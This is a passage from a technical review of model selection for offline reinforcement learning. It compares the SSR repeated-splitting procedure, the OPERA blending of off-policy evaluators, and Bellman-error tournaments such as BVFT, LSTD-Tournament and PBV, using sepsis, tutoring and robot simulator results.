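The proof gives no figure for a small number of splits, but its numbers are enough to calculate one. With five splits, at least three succeed about 90% of the time. This figure is cautious because the policy that stays at the bottom usually scores about 1, so a single success would almost always be enough. The chance that all five splits fail is less than one in a thousand.

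However, more splits can't make up for missing episodes. If the records contain only one good episode, it can't be in both halves, so every split fails. Nie and colleagues put the chance that a random episode goes straight to the top at one in 64. That figure implies that about 18% of 200-episode datasets would contain at most one good episode, though this calculation isn't in the paper either.

The figure of one in 64 appears to be a mistake. It is the chance of moving up six times in a row, but getting from the first state to the sixth takes only five moves, so the chance is one in 32. A typical dataset would then contain six good episodes, a single split would fail only about 3% of the time, and about 1% of datasets would have too few good episodes for any split to work. The theorem still holds because it only requires that bad cases exist, and a chain with one more state has the odds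 used in the proof.

### Split, select, retrain

The procedure that Nie and colleagues proposed is called SSR, for Split-Select-Retrain. The analyst supplies the records, a list of algorithm-hyperparameter pairs and an OPE method, and then takes these steps:

1. Randomly divide the trajectories into two equal halves, one for training and one for validation. Do this $K$ times, starting from the full dataset each time.
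2. On each split, train every pair on the training half and use the OPE method to estimate the value of the resulting policy on the validation half.
3. Average the $K$ estimates for each pair, and select the pair with the highest average.
4. Train the selected pair once more, on all the data, and deploy the resulting policy.

The score of a pair $A$ is

$$G_A = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{V}\left( A(R_k^{\text{train}});\, R_k^{\text{valid}} \right)$$

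where $A(R_k^{\text{train}})$ is the policy that the pair learns from the $k$-th training half, and $\hat{V}$ is its estimated value on the $k$-th validation half.

This score rates a training procedure rather than any one policy. With five splits, each pair produces five policies, which may treat patients quite differently. The analyst discards all five. The hospital would use a sixth policy, trained on twice as many patients, which the analyst trusts because the same procedure did well on average.

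Ordinary *cross-validation* also repeats the training, but it divides the data into non-overlapping parts and uses each part once for validation. More repetitions therefore mean smaller validation sets. With 1,000 patients, each validation set has 200 patients in five-fold cross-validation and 100 in ten-fold, while in SSR it has 500 regardless of the number of repetitions.

The extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation, where each validation set is a single patient. The WIS estimate is then that patient's recorded return, whatever the policy, as in the earlier example of patient B. Averaging these estimates over all patients gives every pair the same score, the average return of the doctors' practice.

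### Results in simulators

Nie and colleagues tested SSR on several kinds of task. For sepsis, they used both the full simulator and the version with hidden variables. They also used TutorBot, a simulated tutor that chooses between encouragement, a guided prompt and a hint for children learning about volume. They built TutorBot from observations of about 200 students in an online study.

Two robot tasks used 200 human demonstrations each. In Can-Paired, a robot arm puts a can in a bin, and half the demonstrations deliberately show it throwing the can away. In Transport, two arms move an object from one bin to another. The remaining tasks were Hopper and HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot. The evaluator was WIS for sepsis and TutorBot, and FQE for the robots.

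The researchers retrained the pair that each selection method chose on the full dataset, so that the comparison would depend only on the selection. The table shows the true returns of the resulting policies.

| Task | Candidate pairs | Two-fold cross-validation | Five-fold cross-validation | SSR, five splits | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, hidden variables, 1,000 patients | 540 | 0.74 | −1.92 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
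| Sepsis, all variables, 200 patients | 383 | −10.26 | −20.32 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| TutorBot, 200 students | 81 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Can-Paired | 35 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Transport | 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper, random | 4 | 325 | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| Hopper, medium | 4 | 1,228 | 1,305 | 1,305 | 1,393 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 4 | 2,530 | 2,530 | 3,658 | 3,658 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 4 | −1 | −1 | 1,922 | 1,922 |
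| HalfCheetah, medium | 4 | 4,290 | 4,290 | 4,290 | 4,518 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 4 | 8,119 | 8,119 | 9,682 | 10,364 |

SSR never did worse than cross-validation. Its advantage was large on both sepsis tasks, on Transport and on the mixed records for the two simulated robots. Its advantage was negligible on Can-Paired, and SSR tied with at least one form of cross-validation on three of the other robot datasets. On the medium HalfCheetah records, SSR did worse than a tournament between Q-functions, which reached 4,422.

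The sepsis result with 1,000 patients is the most impressive, because SSR had to find a good combination of algorithm and settings among 540. The Hopper and HalfCheetah results are weaker evidence, since SSR chose among only four settings of one algorithm. With 200 sepsis patients, SSR selected a better policy than the alternatives did, but it was still far from the best available.

On the 1,000-patient sepsis task, selection by a single split did worst. Over 500 simulated selections, it picked pairs almost uniformly, including many poor ones. The average return was 2.40 with two splits and 6.75 with five. *Bootstrapping*, here resampling the validation set 100 times while keeping the same training set, did not produce good choices either, because it accounts for luck in the evaluation but not in the training.

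In another analysis, averaging improved the whole ranking. BCQ and MBS-QI, two algorithms that avoid actions or states that are rare in the records, made up 90.7% of the top tenth of pairs of algorithm and settings by true performance. Their share of the top tenth was only 9.4% when pairs were ranked by plain WIS, but 68.5% when WIS was averaged over five splits.

These comparisons mostly measure how much the results depend on which split an analyst happens to get. The researchers simulated the chance of getting a particular split by drawing repeatedly from a small pool of stored scores, without generating new patients each time. The averages are therefore less informative about how much the results would change with another hospital's records.

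### Retraining, data size and cost

Nie and colleagues trained the same pairs of algorithm and settings on half of the records and on all of them, then compared the true returns of the resulting policies. Most pairs did better with all the data, and the gain was larger for small datasets and for the harder robot tasks. An analyst who selects a finished policy from a single split gives up this gain, because that policy was not trained on the validation data.

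The benefit of repeated splitting shrinks as the dataset grows. With 200 sepsis patients, most pairs of algorithms and settings produced poor policies, and using five splits was crucial for finding a good one. The gap between the methods narrowed with 1,000 patients and again with 5,000, although SSR still did better than a single split. The researchers suggest using more splits for small datasets and fewer for large ones, where each training run also takes more computation.

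SSR needs $K$ times as many training runs as a single split, plus one at the end. For 540 pairs and five splits, that is 2,701 runs instead of 540. The researchers had a cluster with 112 processors and 16 graphics processors for the whole study. A tournament needs only one training run per pair, but matching each of the 540 pairs against every other takes about 290,000 comparisons.

A shorter list of candidates would reduce the computation needed. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares offline learning algorithms on 114 datasets and derives default settings that carry over well from one dataset to another. It also finds that the choice of hyperparameters can change which algorithm performs best, so an analyst who tries only one setting per algorithm may reject one that would have performed best with other settings. The datasets come from control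 tasks, so the defaults may not suit hospital records.

### What the pipeline leaves untested

SSR does not evaluate the policy it recommends, because that policy is retrained on all the records, leaving none for an independent estimate. Nie and colleagues concede this and suggest that future work could combine training and evaluation through *cross-splitting*, in which different parts of the data alternate between the two uses. The average score of the selected algorithm and settings is a poor substitute for an independent estimate, because it comes from policies trained on half as many patients and the highest of 540 noisy averages is likely to be too high.

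A good training procedure can also produce a bad policy on its final run. In experiments with a simulated walking robot, Bozkurt and colleagues found that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, could significantly alter the result of offline training. SSR averages over this variation when it selects an algorithm and its settings, but it then deploys the policy from a single run. A hospital would have to decide whether to use that policy without a separate estimate of how well it works.

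The algorithm and settings that work best on half of the data may not work best on all of it. For example, a large network may do badly with 500 patients and well with 1,000. Similarly, when Nie and colleagues moved to 5,000 patients, they found that the networks they had used for the smaller datasets were too small, so they added larger ones to the search.

All of the evidence comes from simulators and benchmarks. The robot demonstrations came from people, but the researchers measured the policies' returns in simulation, and they did not test any policy chosen by SSR with real patients or children. Mandel and colleagues, by contrast, tested their selected policies with real players of Refraction.

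The simulated sepsis records are also unusually favourable. The simulated doctor followed a policy optimal for the information available, except for a 5% chance of taking a random action at each step, so every treatment could appear in every state. Hospital records may lack such coverage, and repeated splitting cannot supply the missing cases. Liu and colleagues proved that selecting a policy can take as much data as evaluating one, and that limit applies however many times an analyst splits the same records.

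SSR also needs a good evaluator from the start. On Hopper, the researchers ran it with what the appendix calls "the optimal FQE hyperparameter", but did not explain how they found that setting. For the sepsis task, they describe the best FQE setting as "heuristically chosen". If knowledge of the true returns influenced these choices, the FQE results are better than an analyst with only the records could expect. The main sepsis result avoids this doubt because it uses WIS, which does not depend on such settings. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026), which cites the pipeline, addresses this earlier choice of evaluator.

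## Choosing the method that scores the policies

SSR deploys the algorithm and settings with the highest average score, so a poor evaluator can lead to a bad choice no matter how many splits the analyst uses. Nie and colleagues tried eleven evaluators on the sepsis task with hidden variables, including WIS and the three FQE settings already compared. Of the eight FQE settings, only one led to a positive return, and four led to returns of about −75. Two other forms of importance sampling led to returns of 4.47 and 4.68, compared with 6.75 for WIS.

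### When the recorded state is incomplete

The hidden glucose level and diabetes status break FQE's Markov assumption, so FQE can lose the link between a treatment and its outcome.

In an invented example, doctors give half of their patients drug A and the other half drug B. Drug A brings glucose under control and drug B does not, but the recorded vital signs look the same afterwards. The patients on A go home (+1) and those on B die (−1). FQE starts from the last step, where all the patients are in the same recorded state and the average outcome is 0, so it gives both drugs a value of 0. WIS keeps each patient's treatment and outcome together, so it gives a policy of always using A a value of +1.

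WIS has this advantage only because the simulated doctor could not see the hidden variables either. If real doctors act on something missing from the records, importance sampling gives wrong estimates too.

Pairs that used BCQ or MBS-QI made up 61.1% of the truly best fifth, but even the best FQE setting ranked none of them in its top fifth. The hidden variables can't explain why the eight FQE settings differed so much, since all eight used the same incomplete records.

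### How an unbiased score can favour the worse policy

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill showed in 2017 that importance sampling can favour the worse of two policies, even when the state is complete.

In an invented example, doctors give a new drug to one patient in 100 and a standard drug to the rest. The new drug always earns a return of 1, and the standard drug always earns 0.5. In records of 50 patients, there is a 60.5% chance that nobody received the new drug. If nobody did, ordinary importance sampling gives the new drug a score of 0 and the standard drug a score of about 0.5.

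In the remaining datasets, each patient on the new drug adds 100/50 = 2 to its score, which is far too much. The average over all datasets is exactly 1, so the estimate is unbiased, but the analyst still picks the worse drug about 60% of the time. Longer stays make this mistake more likely, because fewer recorded trajectories match any one policy.

### Blending several estimates

An analyst who doesn't know which evaluator to trust can combine several. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *OPERA*, proposed a way to do this, with Brunskill as the last author. OPERA takes the estimates $\hat V_1, \ldots, \hat V_k$ that $k$ evaluators give for one policy and returns a weighted sum:

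$$\bar V = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \hat V_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i = 1$$

The goal is a low *mean squared error*, the average squared gap between the estimate and the policy's true value $V$ over many possible datasets. Because the weights sum to one, the error of the blend is the same weighted sum of the individual errors, which gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\bar V) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[ (\hat V_i - V)(\hat V_j - V) \right]$$

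The entry $A_{ii}$ is the mean squared error of evaluator $i$, and $A_{ij}$ measures whether evaluators $i$ and $j$ tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose two evaluators have mean squared errors of 4 and 1, and their errors are uncorrelated, so $A_{12} = 0$. The blend's error is $4\alpha_1^2 + (1-\alpha_1)^2$, which is smallest at $\alpha_1 = 0.2$. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, lower than that of either evaluator. A plain average would have an error of 1.25, higher than the better evaluator's error of 1.

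Weights can also be negative. If one evaluator always overestimates the policy's value by 2 and another always overestimates it by 1, weights of −1 and 2 cancel the errors.

The analyst doesn't know $V$ and so can't calculate $A$. OPERA estimates it by bootstrapping. The analyst draws $B$ smaller datasets $D_b$ from the full dataset $D$, with replacement, and runs every evaluator on each one. The estimate of $A$ depends on how far these results fall from the same evaluator's result on the full data:

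$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{n_1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left( \hat V_i(D_b) - \hat V_i(D) \right)\left( \hat V_j(D_b) - \hat V_j(D) \right)$$

Here $n$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of trajectories in the full and the smaller datasets. A standard solver then finds the weights that minimise the estimated error.

If the weights were exactly right, the blend could never be worse than the best evaluator, because it could give that evaluator all the weight. Adding a copy of an evaluator doesn't change the blend, though it would shift a plain average. For estimated weights, Nie and colleagues bound the blend's error by $k^2/n^{2\lambda}$ plus the error of the ideal blend. They assume without proof that the weights approach their ideal values at the rate $n^{-\lambda}$.

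The procedure takes a lot of compute when there are many policies to choose from. For 540 pairs, five splits and 100 resampled datasets, an analyst would have to fit FQE 270,000 times for each FQE setting in the blend.

### How accurate the blend was

The first test used a contextual bandit with ten features, in 180 configurations repeated 30 times each. The evaluators differed in how widely they averaged over similar cases. As the dataset grew, OPERA became more accurate than any single evaluator. On the smallest datasets, it did worse than methods that select one evaluator, mainly because it has no explicit step for rejecting bad evaluators.

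For sepsis, the researchers evaluated an optimal policy and six versions of it with added random actions, averaging the results over 20 trials. FQE stored a separate value for each state and action, so network size was not a factor. The table shows mean squared errors.

| Sepsis task | Patients | OPERA | Importance sampling | WIS | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 200 | 0.221 | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.245 |
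| All variables | 1,000 | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.295 | 0.300 |
| Hidden variables | 200 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.393 |
| Hidden variables | 1,000 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.309 | 0.408 |

OPERA had the lowest error in every row, though its lead was clear only in the first. The best single evaluator was FQE in the first row and ordinary importance sampling in the other three. In the 2022 paper, Nie and colleagues suggested that knowing whether the state is complete is probably enough to pick a fairly good evaluator. That advice would have favoured FQE in the second row, where FQE was the worst of the three. Still, an error of 0.221 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.47, which is large when returns run from −1 to +1.

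In a four-step toy problem, OPERA had lower error than the evaluators it combines in three of four versions. In the fourth, which had hidden states and no randomness, OPERA's error was 1.47, compared with 0.45 for weighted importance sampling (WIS). The bootstrap had estimated the evaluators' errors poorly, so OPERA gave too much weight to ordinary importance sampling, whose error was 6.63.

The largest test used simulated robots from D4RL. For each of six datasets, the researchers trained six policies and estimated their returns with four versions of FQE, which combined two networks with two training lengths. They compared OPERA's blend of the four estimates with a plain average, the single version with the lowest bootstrap error, and BVFT, which chooses among Q-functions by comparing them in pairs. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) beside the range of the six policies'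 true discounted returns.

| Records | OPERA | Lowest bootstrap error | Plain average | BVFT | True returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 13.0 | 15.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 124 to 240 |
| Hopper, medium | 8.5 | 12.5 | 120.8 | 16.4 | 232 to 246 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 46.0 | 65.0 | 218.6 | 140.2 | 318 to 408 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 100.5 | 111.8 | 262.1 | 166.6 | 423 to 602 |
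| Walker2d, medium-replay | 138.3 | 167.4 | 187.2 | 221.5 | 130 to 253 |
| Walker2d, medium | 149.0 | 183.8 | 859.4 | 264.1 | 85 to 253 |

OPERA was the most accurate throughout, but on Walker2d its typical error was about as large as the gap between the best and worst policies. Its estimates could still rank the policies correctly if they were all too high by the same amount. The paper gives no rankings that would show whether they did.

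Nie and colleagues state in their abstract that OPERA can be used to select higher-performing policies in healthcare and robotics. Their experiments measure only the accuracy of value estimates, not the returns of policies chosen with OPERA, so the evidence for better selection is indirect.

### Errors that the bootstrap cannot see

The bootstrap compares each evaluator with itself, so it measures how much an estimate varies but not whether it is consistently too high or too low. An evaluator that returns zero for every policy and dataset never varies, so its estimated error is zero and OPERA gives it all the weight. More realistically, an FQE model that starts at zero and stops training too early would give stable estimates that are far too close to zero.

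A sepsis check with 200 patients shows the problem on a smaller scale. With hidden variables, FQE's true mean squared error was 0.0979, but the bootstrap estimate was 0.0163. For ordinary importance sampling, the true error was 0.0161 and the bootstrap estimate was 0.0088. If the two evaluators' errors were uncorrelated, FQE would get a weight of 14% based on the true errors but 35% based on the bootstrap estimates.

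The bootstrap can also underestimate random error. When all variables were visible, its estimate of importance sampling's error was 0.0056, while the true error was 0.3445. Importance sampling is unbiased, so the likely cause is rare trajectories with very large weights. If such a trajectory is missing from the records, resampling can't produce it.

The theory addresses these problems by assuming *consistency*, which means that an estimate approaches the true value as the dataset grows. If every evaluator is consistent, fixed biases fade with enough data. The proof in the appendix requires only one evaluator that the analyst knows to be consistent, but it uses a different version of the method, which measures each evaluator's deviations from that trusted estimate instead of from its own estimate. This version would catch the evaluator that always returns zero, but the version in the main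 experiments would not, even with unlimited data.

Nie and colleagues tried the change on the sepsis tasks, with ordinary importance sampling as the trusted estimate. It helped slightly in two cases and hurt slightly in the other two, so it seems to be a safeguard that does little harm when trajectories are short. It offers little for long trajectories, where importance sampling is consistent in theory but varies far too much to serve as a reference. In the D4RL tests, all four estimators were FQE models, and the researchers acknowledge that these had no guarantee of consistency, so the support for the method there is purely experimental.

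### Tournaments between Q-functions

A rival approach is to test whether the Q-function that each FQE model produces for the policy satisfies the Bellman equation on held-out records. Analysts can't use the measured Bellman error directly, because it also includes chance variation in what happens next. Tournaments avoid this problem by using the candidate Q-functions to test one another.

Xie and Jiang introduced BVFT (Batch Value-Function Tournament) in 2021. For each pair of candidate Q-functions, it groups the recorded states and actions so that each function gives about the same value throughout a group. It averages the one-step targets within each group to smooth out chance variation, then measures how far a candidate's values are from these averages. BVFT selects the candidate whose largest distance across all its pairings is smallest.

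The theory assumes that the true Q-function is among the candidates and that the data have good coverage. The analyst must also choose how finely to group the values. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data, while most estimators need only four times as much.

Nie and colleagues used BVFT to choose among FQE models in their 2022 experiments, with mixed results. It led to a return of −1.92 on the sepsis task with hidden variables, and its two versions reached 0.21 and 0 on the Transport robot task. All three results were far below SSR's on the same tasks.

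Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replaced the grouping with a simpler test called LSTD-Tournament. It multiplies the one-step error of candidate $Q_i$ by the value that another candidate $Q_k$ gives to the same state and action, and averages over the records:

$$\mathrm{score}(Q_i) = \max_k \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} Q_k(s,a) \left( Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q_i(s', \pi(s')) \right) \right|$$

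The test selects the candidate with the lowest score. Because the errors are not squared, chance variation cancels out. In the earlier example of a patient who may recover or decline, candidate A predicted 5 and then gave values of 0 or 10. Its errors of +5 and −5 average to zero, so its score is 0. Candidate B predicted 7 when the next value was always 5, so its error is always 2 and its score is 7 × 2 = 14. B had the lower squared error, but this test correctly selects A.

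The test would also normally detect a Q-function that is zero everywhere, because its one-step error is minus the reward and other candidates' values would not cancel that out. But the test can't compensate for an incomplete state. In the glucose example, the false Q-function that rates both drugs at zero passes perfectly because the outcomes of +1 and −1 cancel.

LSTD-Tournament's guarantee again requires the true Q-function to be among the candidates. Halving the error takes only four times as much data, but the bound includes a factor that can grow without limit when two candidates are nearly identical. Similar FQE settings could easily produce such candidates.

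Liu and colleagues built versions of Hopper with different gravity or random noise, and treated one version as the real environment. They calculated a candidate Q-function for each of 15 versions by running the policy there many times. The selection methods had 3,200 recorded steps. LSTD-Tournament was reliable across environments, while several competitors did well in some and very badly in others. BVFT mostly matched the results of plain squared error, possibly because the dataset was too small to form useful groups.

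This design partly responds to earlier experiments, including those of Nie and colleagues, that used FQE to produce the candidates. Liu and colleagues object that FQE training is unstable and gives researchers little control over candidate quality. They found that FQE often diverged on policies trained with CQL, a cautious learning algorithm, and report that Nie's group privately confirmed this. Liu and colleagues regard repeated data splitting as a separate question and avoid it by assuming a fixed held-out dataset.

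### Using differences between candidates

In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus address near-identical candidates. Their method, *pairwise Bellman validation* (PBV), multiplies the one-step error of $Q_i$ by the difference $Q_i - Q_j$ instead of by $Q_j$ alone. The ideal multiplier would be the candidate's own error, $Q_i - Q^\pi$, because the resulting average can bound the squared size of that error. $Q_i - Q_j$ is close to this ideal when $Q_j$ is close to $Q^\pi$.

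A poor opponent could make a good candidate look bad, so PBV subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the candidate and the opponent. It then picks the candidate with the smallest worst-case score. The guarantee holds even if no candidate is exactly right, and it does not weaken when candidates are nearly the same.

It does need a condition called *coercivity*, which prevents the average from vanishing when the candidates differ. The condition holds if the policy under evaluation produced the data, but it can fail for a different policy. Coercivity is guaranteed when $\gamma^2 C < 1$, where $C$ is the largest ratio between how often a state and action would come next under the policy and how often they occur in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must be below about 1.02. Coercivity can still hold at larger ratios, but the strictness of this test suggests that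 the condition may be hard to verify for a new treatment policy.

A weighted version of PBV removes the condition by weighting the records to resemble the situations the policy would encounter. Estimating those weights creates another selection problem, for which the paper proposes another tournament.

The table shows the average error in the estimated policy value after selection with 3,200 validation steps. DeepOPE is a set of 220 harder cases with 60 neural-network FQE candidates each. Errors on DeepOPE are fractions of the range between the lowest and highest policy values.

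| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Weighted PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, basic | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

PBV clearly improved on LSTD-Tournament when the candidates came from altered simulators. With FQE candidates, which are closer to what an analyst would have, the two tournaments performed almost equally, and the average error was about 60% of the range of policy values. These averages don't show whether the selectors failed to pick good candidates or no good candidates existed. In separate tests where about a tenth of the trajectories came from the policy under evaluation, weighted PBV had the lowest average error.

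Van der Laan and colleagues treat Brunskill's methods as addressing different problems. They group OPERA with methods that combine finished value estimates and SSR with methods that tune a whole learning pipeline, while PBV selects a Q-function for one fixed policy. They add that PBV, unlike ModBE, doesn't need nested classes. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested OPERA, so the only direct comparison between blending and a tournament in these papers is OPERA's against BVFT.
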